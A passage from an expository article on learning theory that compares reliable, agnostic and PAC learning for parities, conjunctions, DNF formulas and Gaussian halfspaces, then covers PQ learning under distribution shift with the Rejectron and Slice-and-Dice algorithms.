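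On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected schemes and are withholding the methods, but they said the weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. Two of the post-quantum standards rest on structured lattice problems, so the announcement gives no reason to doubt that LWE is hard.

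It gives no information about LPN, which neither the companies nor CIRG mentions. The recent attacks closest to LPN are on encryption based on error-correcting codes, since LPN amounts to decoding a random linear code. *Beyond LWE* describes a series of attacks between 2024 and 2026 on one family, the binary Goppa codes. These attacks exploit the codes' special structure, which the random equations of LPN lack.

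## Parities and conjunctions: a clearer gap, and a limit

A majority agrees with a parity only slightly more often than chance, so LPN makes agnostic learning of majorities hard only at very high accuracy. That restriction does not apply when the concept class is parities. Kalai and Kanade observed that parities have a polynomial-time reliable learner, although an efficient agnostic learner for them would solve LPN. *Hardness of improper one-sided learning of conjunctions for all uniformly falsifiable CSPs* (Durgin and Juba, 2018) had already listed parities and disjunctions as rare exceptions, since most one-sided learning looks hard.

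### Learning a parity from its negative examples

Kalai and Kanade obtain their learner through PQ learning, a model of shifted test data. Written out directly, with bits as 0 and 1, it has three steps:

1. Collect the negative examples and ignore the positive ones.
2. Compute their linear span V, which contains every input that is a sum of some of them, adding bit by bit modulo 2. The all-zero input always belongs to V, as the sum of none.
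3. Answer negative on V and positive everywhere else.

(The class also includes the always-positive function, so if the sample has no negative examples, the learner answers positive everywhere.)

For example, if the inputs have three bits and the negative examples are 110 and 011, then V consists of 000, 110, 011 and 101, the sum of the two examples. The learner answers positive on the other four inputs, 100, 010, 001 and 111, so it computes the parity of all three bits.

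The learner rejects 101 without having seen it. If 101 sometimes occurs with a positive label, the learner misses it, but so does every parity that rejects 110 and 011. To reject 110, a parity must include both x1 and x2 or neither, and to reject 011, it must include both x2 and x3 or neither. Only the parity of all three bits and the empty parity, which is always negative, meet both conditions, and both reject 101.

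The general proof uses the linearity of parities, meaning that the parity of a sum of inputs is the sum of their parities. A parity that rejects every negative example therefore rejects all of V. The best parity with no false positives rejects every negative example in the sample, so it accepts only inputs outside V, where the learner also answers positive. The learner's false negative rate is thus at most opt+, without the additional ε that is allowed.

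A false positive is a negative example outside V. As long as such examples make up more than a fraction ε of the data, each new example enlarges V with probability greater than ε. Each enlargement adds a dimension, and V can have at most n dimensions, so on average n/ε examples are enough. For 100 bits and ε = 1%, that is 10,000 examples, and 13,000 are enough with probability above 99%. Gaussian elimination computes the span in about 130 million bit operations, which takes a laptop roughly a second.

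The learner's output doesn't have to be a parity. If 110 is the only negative example, the output accepts six of the eight inputs, while every nonempty parity accepts exactly four.

### The negative side, and when to abstain

The mirror rule uses only the positive examples. A parity that accepts all of them must also accept any sum of an odd number of them, because an odd number of ones sums to 1 modulo 2. The negative reliable learner predicts positive on the set A of all such sums and negative everywhere else. By the same reasoning as before, its false negatives are rare and its false positive rate is at most opt−.

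Combining the two learners gives a fully reliable one:

| | In V | Outside V |
|---|---|---|
| In A | ? (the examples conflict) | Positive |
| Outside A | Negative | ? (the examples don't settle the label) |

Suppose the data consist of four equally common examples, with 110 and 011 negative and 100 and 101 positive. Then A contains only 100 and 101. The learner labels 100, 110 and 011 correctly and abstains on 101, which is in both sets, so its abstention rate is 25%.

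The best error-free pair of parities abstains 50% of the time. Its c+ does not accept 101, and any parity that accepts both 100 and 101 also accepts either 110 or 011. The learner abstains less often than this pair because it isn't restricted to parities.

### Agnostic learning of parities

In LPN with 10% noise, the hidden parity has a 10% error rate on the noisy labels. An agnostic learner with ε = 10% must find a hypothesis with an error rate of at most 20%. If the hypothesis disagrees with the hidden parity on a fraction e of the inputs, its error rate on the noisy labels is 0.1 + 0.8e, so e is at most 12.5%.

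That is accurate enough to recover the hidden subset. A learner can test bit i by drawing a random input and comparing the hypothesis's answers before and after flipping that bit. The parity changes exactly when bit i is in the subset, and both answers are correct at least 75% of the time. For 100 bits, a majority vote over 100 random inputs per bit almost certainly identifies the whole subset.

A polynomial-time agnostic learner would therefore disprove the assumption that LPN has no polynomial-time algorithm. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (August 2026) still relies on this assumption. On uniformly random inputs, agnostically learning parities and LPN are about equally hard. *Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth* (2026) notes that known methods reduce learning parities from adversarial label noise to learning them from random noise.

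The evidence of hardness would be stronger if the learner had to output a parity. *Privacy Induces Robustness* (2022) cites a result of Johan Håstad that reaching even slightly above 50% accuracy is then NP-hard. Servedio reports that this extends to learners that output low-degree polynomials modulo 2. But an agnostic learner may output any efficient rule, and the evidence for that case rests on the assumption that learning parity with noise (LPN) is hard.

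The reliable learner does not solve LPN. The flipped labels soon make both V and A contain every input, so the learner abstains everywhere. Full reliability permits this on such noisy data, and the separation, though real, depends on it.

The positive reliable learner still works when many inputs that the target parity rejects are labeled positive, in any pattern, but a single wrong negative label can ruin it. In the three-bit example, adding 100 as a negative example extends V to all eight inputs, so the learner never answers positive. Leaving out each example in turn would deal with one such mistake, but handling k mistakes among m examples would mean trying about m^k combinations.

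This fragility doesn't weaken the separation, which is much cleaner than the one for majorities:

| | Majorities | Parities |
|---|---|---|
| Time for fully reliable learning | 2^Õ(√n) | Polynomial |
| Assumption that makes agnostic learning slower | LPN takes more than 2^(n^0.51) steps | LPN has no polynomial-time algorithm |
| Accuracy at which the gap appears | ε of about 0.16/√n | Fixed ε, such as 10% |

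For majorities, the comparison is between two exponential running times, and the gap depends on the exact exponent for LPN. For parities, learning with the option to abstain has a practical algorithm, while learning that must always predict is hard under a standard cryptographic assumption. If the best known LPN algorithm is close to optimal, the gap is between polynomial time and nearly 2^(n/log n).

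### Conjunctions and the choice of what to miss

Conjunctions are easy to PAC learn with an algorithm that uses only positive examples and mirrors the elimination algorithm for disjunctions. The same algorithm is a negative reliable learner.

Positive reliability is much harder for conjunctions. Adding literals helps exclude negative examples but also excludes positive ones, so the learner has to find the combination that excludes the fewest positive examples. Durgin and Juba cite a 1988 proof by Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant that finding the best conjunction is NP-hard. Nader Bshouty and Lynn Burroughs noted in 2005 that it is NP-hard even to come within a factor n^(1−γ) of the best acceptance rate, for any constant γ > 0.

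These results apply only to learners that output a conjunction. For learners that can output any hypothesis, Durgin and Juba credit Bshouty and Burroughs with observing that a positive reliable learner for conjunctions could be used to PAC learn DNF formulas. A similar argument turns an agnostic learner for majorities into a DNF learner, but this one needs only the weaker reliable learner, because a term of a DNF formula never makes a false positive.

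Suppose a DNF formula with 10 terms labels the data and half the examples are positive.

1. Every positive example satisfies at least one term, so some term accepts at least a tenth of the positives, or 5% of all examples. It misses at most 45% and accepts no negatives.
2. A positive reliable learner with ε = 1.25% therefore has at most 1.25% false positives and 46.25% false negatives, for a total error of at most 47.5%.
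3. Boosting reruns the learner on reweighted data. The formula still labels every example correctly, so step 2 applies again. If the new weights make one label clearly more common, a constant answer already beats 50%.
4. A weighted vote over about 3,700 such hypotheses has an error below 1% on the sample.

With s terms, the advantage over guessing is about 1/(4s) and the number of rounds grows as s², so the procedure takes polynomial time if the reliable learner does. The reliable learner must be distribution-free, because the reweighting can produce almost any distribution.

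A fully reliable learner would do just as well. In the same example, the pair with the best term as c+ and the always-positive function as c− abstains at most 95% of the time. With ε = 1%, the learner abstains at most 96% of the time and is wrong at most 1% of the time. Replacing each "?" with a coin flip gives an error of at most 49%, which boosting can again reduce. So the option to abstain does not make conjunctions easy to learn.

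Durgin and Juba also found an argument that avoids DNF formulas. It starts from the problem of deciding whether a list of clauses was drawn at random or some assignment satisfies them all. They label the given clauses negative and mix in random clauses labelled positive. They encode each clause with one bit per literal, set to 1 if the clause lacks that literal.

If an assignment satisfies the given clauses, each clause contains at least one literal that the assignment makes true. A random clause with three literals has a one in eight chance of containing no such literal, and a conjunction can check for this. A positive reliable learner will therefore find a pattern. If the given clauses are random too, there is no pattern to find.

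The same reduction works for every type of constraint that fails when its inputs are all true or all false. Learning conjunctions is hard if, for even one of these types, satisfiable systems stay hard to tell from random ones at every polynomial number of constraints, provided the constraints are long enough. This basis for hardness is broad, although Durgin and Juba point out that some earlier assumptions about random constraints turned out to be false.

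### What is known about learning DNF formulas

The evidence that DNF formulas have no polynomial-time PAC learner has become much stronger. Servedio reports that learning them is hard when the output must also be a DNF formula, unless NP = RP (every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm). Vitaly Feldman extended this result to learners with membership queries.

For a long time, the main evidence that learning is hard for learners that may output anything was that no one had found an efficient algorithm. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's*, derived hardness from the assumption that random K-SAT formulas are hard to refute. The fast 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 do not contradict this assumption, since they still take far longer than polynomial time. Later results start from other assumptions, including a version of LPN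 in which each equation involves few variables.

In November 2026, Gal Vardi's *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* gave what Vardi believes is the first such result for polynomial-size DNF formulas based on LWE. The proof uses an encryption scheme in which anyone can encrypt but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt. Encrypting random bits produces labelled examples, with the ciphertext as input and the bit as label. The rule to learn is decryption with the secret key, so a successful learner could decrypt new ciphertexts, which would break the scheme and hence LWE.

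Vardi expands each ciphertext into tables of precomputed values so that decryption can be written as a small DNF formula. Decryption then reads only a few bits of the tables, at positions that depend on the secret key. Any function of k bits can be written as a DNF formula with at most 2^k terms, one for each setting of the bits that the function accepts.

The result assumes that solving plain LWE in dimension n takes more than about 2^(n^0.51) steps, which is stronger than assuming only that no polynomial-time algorithm solves it. CIRG reports no improved attack on plain LWE.

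Even under the strongest version of the assumption, that LWE takes exponential time, the proof rules out only learners faster than about n^(log n), up to a factor of (log log n)² in the exponent. A polynomial-time algorithm for reliably learning conjunctions is therefore very unlikely to exist, but the proof doesn't rule out algorithms far faster than the best known one, which takes about 2^(n^(1/3)) steps.

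### PAC, then reliable, then agnostic

Conjunctions and parities give Kalai and Kanade a gap on each side of reliable learning:

| Gap | Class that shows it | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable learning is harder than PAC learning | Conjunctions | DNF formulas have no polynomial-time PAC learner |
| Agnostic learning is harder than reliable learning | Parities | LPN has no polynomial-time algorithm |

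In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026), Klivans, Patel and colleagues restate this order and call reliable learning "strictly easier" than agnostic learning. That is fair if one accepts the LPN assumption. An unconditional proof of either gap would prove that P differs from NP, because if P equalled NP, a learner could find the best conjunction or parity for any sample in polynomial time.

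Neither parities nor conjunctions show both gaps. Parities are as easy to learn reliably as to PAC learn, up to polynomial factors, and conjunctions are already hard to learn reliably. Majorities may show both gaps. They are easy to PAC learn, but they can express conjunctions, so a polynomial-time reliable learner for them would also learn DNF formulas. At very high accuracy, agnostic learning of majorities is even harder than reliable learning if LPN is hard enough.

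## Halfspaces on Gaussian data

The learners for majorities and parities work for every input distribution. Reliably learning all halfspaces under every distribution seems hard, because halfspaces can express conjunctions, which look hard to learn reliably. Gaussian inputs make the problem much easier. *Reliable Learning of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals*, by Ilias Diakonikolas, Lisheng Ren and Nikos Zarifis, gives a reliable learner for this case whose running time grows far more slowly with the dimension than any known agnostic learner's.

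### Thresholds and bias

An input x is now a list of d real numbers, each drawn independently from the standard normal distribution. The labels are still arbitrary. A halfspace accepts x when ⟨w, x⟩ ≥ t, where w is a unit vector. The input distribution is the same in every direction, so the fraction of inputs that a halfspace accepts depends only on t. This fraction is 50% at t = 0, 15.9% at t = 1, 2.3% at t = 2 and 0.13% at t = 3.

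The bias of a halfspace is the probability of its rarer answer. Here α always means the bias of the best reliable halfspace, which has no false positives and the fewest false negatives. α is 10% whether that halfspace accepts 10% or 90% of the inputs. For small α, t² is proportional to log(1/α), which is why log(1/α) appears in the running times.

### How slow agnostic learning is

L1 regression learns halfspaces agnostically in time d^O(1/ε²), because a polynomial needs degree about 1/ε² to approximate a halfspace to within ε on average over Gaussian inputs. No known algorithm has a better exponent. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) gives a learner that matches this exponent and outputs a halfspace.

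One reason to think the exponent is optimal comes from statistical query (SQ) algorithms, which get information about the data only through queries. Each query specifies a bounded function of an example, such as "1 if x1 is positive and the label is negative, otherwise 0", and a tolerance τ. The answer is a number within τ of the function's true average. Estimating such an average from data takes about 1/τ² examples, so a query with tolerance d^(−k) corresponds to about d^(2k) examples.

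Diakonikolas, Daniel Kane, Thanasis Pittas and Zarifis proved in 2021 that every SQ algorithm for this agnostic task needs either 2^(d^Ω(1)) queries or a tolerance of d^(−Ω(1/ε²)). The bound applies to a broad family of algorithms, including L1 regression, which can run on statistical queries, but not to all algorithms. For example, the reliable learner for parities uses Gaussian elimination, which needs the individual examples, and no efficient SQ algorithm learns parities.

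Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren (2023), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression*, give evidence of hardness that applies to every algorithm, assuming that the learning with errors (LWE) problem takes nearly exponential time to solve. They divide space into thin parallel stripes perpendicular to a hidden direction s and give the stripes alternating labels. Under the LWE assumption, no fast algorithm can distinguish these labels from coin flips.

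Some halfspace still does slightly better than chance on the stripes. Let T be the combined width of a positive and a negative stripe, and suppose the inputs between 0 and T/2 along s are positive.

1. One halfspace accepts everything above T/6 along s, and another accepts everything below T/3.
2. Between the two cuts, both halfspaces are right.
3. Everywhere else they disagree, so exactly one of them is wrong.
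4. Their error rates therefore add up to 100% minus the probability of landing between the cuts, and at least one of them has an error rate below 50%.

The advantage is proportional to T. An agnostic learner with ε well below T has to find this advantage, and could then distinguish the striped labels from random labels.

For ε = 1/log d, the resulting lower bound on the running time is roughly d^((log d)^0.99), which grows faster than any polynomial. But the theorem requires ε to shrink slightly faster than 1/√(log d) as d grows. At a fixed ε such as 1%, the evidence for the exponent 1/ε² is the SQ bound. Klivans and Kothari's reduction from LPN with small hidden subsets applies at fixed ε, but it gives a lower bound of only d^Ω(log(1/ε)), and reliable learning can take that long too. Diakonikolas, Ren and Zarifis also cite a 2023 paper by Stefan Tiegel that derives agnostic hardness from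 worst-case lattice problems.

All these bounds are for learners whose error must be within ε of opt. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren note that polynomial time is enough if the error may be a constant multiple of opt, plus ε. On the stripes, where opt is just under 50%, random guessing already meets that weaker guarantee.

### Looking for a region without negatives

Every input that a halfspace h accepts is either a correctly accepted positive or a false positive. So

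false−(h) = (fraction of positive examples) − (fraction that h accepts) + false+(h).

The first term is the same for every h, and the second depends only on the threshold t. The learner therefore has to find a halfspace that accepts almost no negative examples and has as low a threshold as possible. It can ignore the positive examples when choosing a direction, as the learners for disjunctions and parities do.

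If the best reliable halfspace accepts at least half of the inputs, this search is easy. The origin is then in the accepted region or on its boundary, and the negative examples are on the other side. The learner looks for the boundary farthest from the origin that still separates it from the negatives. This boundary is as far from the origin as the convex hull of the negatives, the smallest convex set containing them. Convex optimisation finds this boundary in time polynomial in d and 1/ε.

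If the best halfspace accepts less than half of the inputs, the origin is on the rejected side with the negatives. The boundary should then be as close to the origin as possible while keeping all the negatives on the rejected side. This problem is not convex, because two very different directions can both work while the directions between them fail.

### The running time

For the general case, Diakonikolas, Ren and Zarifis give an algorithm that uses

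d^O(log(min(1/α, 1/ε))) · min( 2^(log(1/ε)^O(log(1/α))) , 2^poly(1/ε) )

examples and runs in time polynomial in that number. The 1/ε appears in the first exponent because a constant answer is good enough once α is at most ε/2. The second factor does not depend on d. For constant α, the whole expression is polynomial in d and quasi-polynomial in 1/ε, meaning 2 to the power of a fixed power of log(1/ε).

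At ε = 0.01, the exponents of d compare as follows, with natural logarithms and without the unknown constants that multiply them.

| Task | Exponent of d | Value at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Agnostic | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| Reliable, α = 10% | log(1/α) | 2.3 |
| Reliable, α = 1% or less | log(1/ε) | 4.6 |

The hidden constants are large. At α = 10%, the proof uses a polynomial of degree at least 195, and the algorithm must estimate averages of products of that many coordinates. The second factor depends even more heavily on the constant in its exponent. With α at 10% and ε at 1%, it is about 2^34 if that constant is 1 and about 2^38,000 if it is 3. So the theorem establishes a large gain as d grows but does not provide a practical algorithm.

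### What the negative examples reveal

The best reliable halfspace, with direction w* and threshold t, never accepts a negative example, so every negative example lies below t along w*. The algorithm relies on this fact about negative labels, since positive examples can lie on either side of the threshold.

This restriction leaves a trace in the moments of the negatives, the averages of powers of their coordinates. Take t = 1 and write z for ⟨w*, x⟩. Over all Gaussian inputs, the averages of z, z² and z³ are 0, 1 and 0. Now consider the polynomial

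p(z) = (z − 1)(z + 1)² = z³ + z² − z − 1.

The average of p(z) over all inputs is 0 + 1 − 0 − 1 = 0. But p(z) is negative for every z below 1 except −1, so its average over the negative examples is below zero. So the first three moments of the negative examples along w* cannot all match those of a Gaussian, however the labels are chosen.

The deviation must also be large enough to measure, but this cubic is close to zero near z = −1 and z = 1. Diakonikolas, Ren and Zarifis use a higher-degree polynomial that stays well below zero on the whole region where negatives can occur. Its degree is of order log(1/α) when α is small.

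Since the learner does not know w*, it estimates every moment up to this degree, including mixed ones such as the average of x1·x2·x5. There are about d^k moments of degree k, which accounts for the factor d^O(log(1/α)) in the running time. The learner arranges the moments' deviations from their Gaussian values into matrices and uses a singular value decomposition to find the directions in which they are largest.

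These directions span a subspace that contains a noticeable part of w*. The subspace may also contain misleading directions, since the labels can depend on other features of the input. However, if the negatives make up a sizeable fraction of a Gaussian sample, their total deviation from the Gaussian distribution is limited, so the subspace's dimension does not grow with d. A random direction in the subspace therefore has a fair chance of being usefully correlated with w*.

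### The random walk

One such direction is usually far from w*, so the algorithm improves its guess in small steps. It starts from a random w and repeats the following:

1. Test the halfspace with direction w and threshold t on fresh data, and stop if its false positive rate is at most ε/2.
2. Otherwise, keep only the inputs that this halfspace accepts, and remove their component along w.
3. Estimate the moments of the negatives among them, and choose a random direction v from the resulting subspace.
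4. Replace w by w + λv for a small step size λ, and rescale it to length 1.

Step 2 produces a smaller copy of the original problem. The coordinates perpendicular to w are independent of ⟨w, x⟩, so they remain standard Gaussian. Write w* as a·w + b·w′, where w′ is perpendicular to w, a and b are positive, and a² + b² = 1. If ⟨w, x⟩ ≥ t and ⟨w′, x⟩ ≥ t for some positive t, then ⟨w*, x⟩ ≥ (a + b)·t ≥ t. The best halfspace therefore accepts x, so x has a positive label.

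Every negative example that survives step 2 therefore lies below t along w′, just as every original negative lies below t along w*. The moments now reveal something about w′, the part of w* that the current guess lacks. (The paper's overview describes the surviving region as a thin strip, but the algorithm keeps everything that the current halfspace accepts.)

If v has an inner product of at least c with the missing part of w*, a step of size c/2 raises ⟨w, w*⟩ by at least c²/8. The algorithm cannot check whether this has happened, because w* is unknown and two very different directions can have almost the same error rate, so a better guess need not have fewer errors. It also cannot check whether w points towards w* or away from it, so it reverses w at random before each step.

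The algorithm can reliably check only its final result, by testing whether the halfspace accepts almost no negatives. It therefore has to guess correctly many times in a row, and it starts again whenever a run fails. If each step succeeds with probability 1/3 and 20 successful steps are needed, the algorithm needs about 3^20, or 3.5 billion, complete runs on average, whereas it would need only about 60 attempts at single steps if it could check each step and repeat the failures.

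The restarts produce the second factor in the running time but do not raise the power of d. Diakonikolas, Ren and Zarifis leave open whether a factor polynomial in 1/ε would be enough.

The walk also requires the value of t. The algorithm tries values of α from 50% downwards, in steps of ε/100, and stops at the first one that yields a halfspace with few false positives. A halfspace with a larger α accepts more inputs, so this one accepts nearly as many inputs as the best reliable halfspace, or more.

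### Why the exponent cannot be constant

SQ algorithms cannot avoid the dependence on log(1/α). Diakonikolas, Ren and Zarifis prove that when α is below some constant and ε is below α/3, an SQ learner needs either 2^(d^Ω(1)) queries or a tolerance of d^(−Ω(log(1/α))).

The proof uses labels that depend on a hidden direction but affect the moments as little as possible. The fraction α of inputs furthest along this direction have only positive labels. The rest have random labels, with probabilities chosen so that half of all examples are positive and both classes have exactly Gaussian moments up to a degree of order log(1/α). Queries about moments up to that degree therefore return the same answers as they would for coin-flip labels.

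A reliable learner would distinguish the hidden-direction data from data with coin-flip labels. On the hidden-direction data, its hypothesis must accept more than 2ε of correctly labelled positives and at most ε of negatives. No hypothesis can do this with coin-flip labels, because any region contains about as many negatives as positives.

Both gaps appear in a single class, Gaussian halfspaces, at least for SQ algorithms. PAC learning takes polynomial time, while the exponent is of order log(1/ε) for reliable learning in the worst case and 1/ε² for agnostic learning.

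### Full reliability

The complement of a halfspace is also a halfspace, apart from the boundary, so swapping the labels turns the algorithm into a negative reliable learner. Combining the two learners in the usual way gives a fully reliable one. The separation therefore holds for learning with the option to abstain as well as for its one-sided versions.

Unless c+ or c− is constant, the best error-free pair on Gaussian data has parallel boundaries and abstains on the slab between them. This is because the region where c+ predicts positive and the region where c− predicts negative can overlap only with probability zero, and two halfspaces with non-parallel boundaries always overlap with positive probability under a Gaussian.

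For example, suppose all inputs above 1 along some direction are positive, all inputs below −2 are negative, and the labels in between are random. The pair predicts positive on 15.9% of the inputs, predicts negative on 2.3%, and abstains on the other 81.9%. The negative reliable learner, with α = 2.3%, has the harder task.

### Beyond one halfspace and exact Gaussians

In *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models*, Diakonikolas and colleagues extend the one-sided result to inputs that are only roughly Gaussian. They require events that are very unlikely under the Gaussian to be unlikely under the actual distribution too. A Gaussian whose centre is shifted by a fixed distance meets this condition.

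They also replace the single halfspace with a union of k halfspaces, which accepts an input if any of the k does. If the inputs satisfy the condition with fixed parameters, positive reliable learning of these unions takes time d^O(log(k/ε)).

Their proof shows why one-sided learning avoids much of the difficulty of arbitrary labels. If we delete every example that the best concept misclassifies, the remaining data are noise-free. The best concept makes no false positives, so every deleted example is labeled positive and all the negatives remain. A learner that chooses its hypothesis from the negatives alone therefore has the same information as it would with noise-free data.

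For unions of halfspaces, this argument gives only a positive reliable learner. By symmetry, it gives only a negative reliable learner for intersections. Because neither class gets both learners, the argument doesn't give a fast fully reliable learner for either class. The same obstacle arises for disjunctions of majorities.

### When the benchmark accepts negatives

The deletion argument fails if the best concept makes false positives, since some negatives would then disappear too. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, by Jizhou Huang and Brendan Juba, proves that a task of this kind is hard under the LWE assumption. The paper calls the task positive-reliable learning but defines the term differently from Diakonikolas, Ren and Zarifis.

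The purity of a halfspace here means the fraction of positives among the inputs it accepts. In Huang and Juba's definition, the learner must output a homogeneous halfspace, one with t = 0, whose purity is within ε of the highest possible among such halfspaces.

| | Diakonikolas, Ren and Zarifis | Huang and Juba |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Best halfspace that accepts no negatives | Homogeneous halfspace with the highest purity |
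| Can the benchmark accept negatives? | No | Yes |
| Requirement | False positives at most ε, false negatives at most opt+ + ε | Purity within ε of the best |
| Is "always negative" allowed as an answer? | Yes | No |

The hard data are again stripes. If each stripe has width 0.05, the halfspace in the hidden direction has a purity of about 51%. Under Huang and Juba's definition, a learner with a small enough ε must find a halfspace that is nearly as good, so it must detect the stripes. Every halfspace accepts some negatives, so under the other definition the benchmark is the always-negative function, which a learner can return directly.

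In fact, Huang and Juba's task is agnostic learning in another form. A homogeneous halfspace h accepts exactly half of the inputs, so the formula for false negatives gives

err(h) = (fraction of positive examples) + 1/2 − purity(h).

The halfspace with the highest purity also has the lowest total error, and coming within ε of the highest purity means coming within ε of the lowest error. The hardness result is compatible with the fast reliable learner because it concerns learning that must always predict.

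If the best purity is 100%, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Some homogeneous halfspace then accepts no negatives, and the convex search finds a halfspace that accepts at least half of the inputs and has a false positive rate of at most ε. Moving its boundary to the origin can only remove accepted inputs, so the resulting homogeneous halfspace has a purity of at least 1 − 2ε.

Less is known about benchmarks that make only a few mistakes. Huang and Juba cite their earlier algorithm, which outputs a classifier that accepts negatives at about the square root of the benchmark's rate. If the best purity is 99%, the algorithm achieves about 90%, ignoring logarithmic factors. The new hardness proof does not cover this range, because its benchmark is right only slightly more than half the time. Tolerant reliability also allows the benchmark to err, but with a separate limit for each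 kind of error.

The paper's other theorem, on agnostic learning, strengthens the case for a separation. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren's argument uses cuts at T/6 and T/3, which do not pass through the origin, so it does not cover homogeneous halfspaces. Huang and Juba show that the homogeneous halfspace in the hidden direction also beats 50%, because on its accepted side each positive stripe is slightly closer to the centre, and so slightly more probable, than the negative stripe after it. Therefore, if LWE takes nearly exponential time, agnostic learning of homogeneous halfspaces with ε = 1/log d takes more than polynomial time.

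Fully reliable learning of the same class, together with the two constant functions, takes polynomial time even at this accuracy. It uses the convex search for positive reliability and repeats it with the labels swapped for negative reliability. The separation for homogeneous halfspaces on Gaussian inputs therefore assumes that LWE is hard, rather than that learners are restricted to statistical queries.

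## Test inputs that differ from the training data

In all the settings so far, future inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples. In practice they often don't. For example, a spam filter trained on last year's messages has to classify this year's. After such a shift, a learner that must always answer can fail completely even if the labels contain no noise, but the option to abstain makes learning possible again.

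### Why a learner that must answer fails

Suppose every training input is the same point u, every test input is another point v, and C contains two concepts that agree on u but differ on v. Both concepts fit the training labels equally well. Whatever label the learner gives v, at least one of the two concepts disagrees with it, and if that concept is the true one, the learner is wrong on the whole test set.

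Training on more varied data doesn't prevent a high error rate on test inputs from a different distribution. A classifier with an error rate of 1% on the training distribution still gets some inputs wrong, and an adversary can raise the error rate to 100% by filling the test set with copies of one of them. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues point out in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020) that inputs a classifier gets wrong can also become common without an adversary, as when a classifier trained on lung scans from before 2019 is used on scans from a wave of COVID-19 cases.

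Abstention alone is not enough either, because if the learner decides where to abstain before it sees any test inputs, an adversary can look for an input outside that region that the learner misclassifies and repeat it. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore also give the learner the unlabeled test inputs, so that it can detect a suspicious cluster.

They illustrate this with an unknown interval on a line, where points inside the interval are positive and the rest are negative. If all the training examples are negative, the interval must lie in a gap between neighbouring training points, but the learner cannot tell which gap. Suppose there are 100,000 training points and 100,000 test points. The learner can abstain on every gap that holds more than 1,000 test points and answer negative everywhere else. The true interval lies in a single gap, so the learner makes at most 1,000 errors, or 1% of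 the test set. Fewer than 100 gaps can hold more than 1,000 test points, and with so many training points, a gap almost never contains more than 0.02% of the training distribution. The learner therefore abstains on less than 2% of inputs from that distribution.

### PQ learning

Goldwasser and colleagues generalised this example to PQ learning. The learner receives examples from a distribution P, labelled by some concept f in C, and unlabelled inputs from another distribution Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must output a partial classifier that

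- gives a wrong answer on at most a fraction ε of the inputs from Q
- abstains on at most a fraction ε of the inputs from P

The training distribution P and the test distribution Q may be any two distributions. The limit on errors applies to Q because the classifier has to work there. A similar limit on abstentions would be impossible to meet for some Q. If P and Q have no inputs in common, the training labels may not determine the label of any test input, and the only safe classifier abstains on all of Q. The limit on abstentions therefore applies to P, which still prevents the classifier from abstaining everywhere.

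It also limits the abstention rate on Q to at most the rate on P plus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. The more the two distributions overlap, the smaller this distance is. If 70% of the test inputs come from P and 30% are of an entirely new kind, the distance is 30%. With ε = 1%, the classifier then abstains on at most 31% of the test inputs.

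The definition doesn't limit errors on P, but a PQ learner can limit them too if its test data is an equal mixture of inputs from P and Q and ε is halved. An error rate of at most ε/2 on the mixture means that the error rates on P and Q add up to at most ε.

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, trains a classifier h and then searches C for concepts that agree with h on the training data but disagree with it on many test inputs. It abstains wherever one of these concepts disagrees with h. In a small experiment on handwritten letters, a variant trained on lower-case letters abstained mostly on capitals and on misclassified letters that an adversary had repeated in the test set.

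With m labelled and m unlabelled examples and a class C of VC dimension d, Rejectron's error and abstention rates are of order √(d/m), up to a logarithmic factor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no learner can improve on √(d/m) for every class. But the search takes a lot of computation. Rejectron labels the training inputs with h's answers and the test inputs with the opposite answers, then looks for the concept in C that makes the fewest errors on this artificial data. This search is agnostic learning with a hypothesis from C, which is NP-hard for many simple classes.

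### Slice-and-Dice

Kalai and Kanade showed that PQ learning needs only a reliable learner. Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, has six steps:

1. Learn an ordinary classifier c from the labelled examples. A reliable learner can do this, since the labels are noise-free.
2. Slice the inputs into those that c labels negative and those that c labels positive.
3. For the negative slice, build a mixed data set. Half of it consists of training examples from the slice with their true labels, and half consists of test inputs from the slice, all labelled positive.
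4. Run a positive reliable learner on the mixture and abstain on everything that its hypothesis accepts.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the test inputs that remain. Stop when a new hypothesis accepts less than a fraction ε/2 of them, or when they make up at most a fraction ε of Q.
6. Do the same for the positive slice, with the labels reversed and a negative reliable learner.

Wherever the algorithm doesn't abstain, it gives c's answer. (If a slice contains less than a fraction ε of P, it abstains on the whole slice.)

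The abstentions fall almost entirely on inputs from Q. Because c is nearly always right on P, nearly all training examples in the negative slice are negative. The hypotheses make almost no false positives, so they accept very few of these examples.

Errors on Q are rare for the following reason. The true concept f makes no false positives on the mixture, because it agrees with the labels of all the training examples and all the test inputs are labeled positive. The reliable learner must therefore accept nearly as many of the test inputs as f does. When it can find almost nothing more to accept, f must be negative on nearly all the remaining test inputs, so c's negative answers there are nearly all correct.

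Step 3 labels every test input positive, so many labels in the mixture are wrong, but every mistake is a negative input labeled positive. A reliable learner can handle mistakes of this kind. A PAC learner has no guarantee on such data, and an agnostic learner is stronger than the task requires.

Each round before the last removes at least a fraction ε/2 of the remaining test inputs, so (2/ε) · ln(1/ε) rounds are enough. The full algorithm runs each slice with a quarter of the final ε. If the final ε is 10%, each slice uses 2.5% and takes up to 295 rounds, and each round calls the reliable learner with an accuracy parameter of about 0.00004. The running time is still polynomial if the reliable learner's is.

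### Four points that show why slicing is necessary

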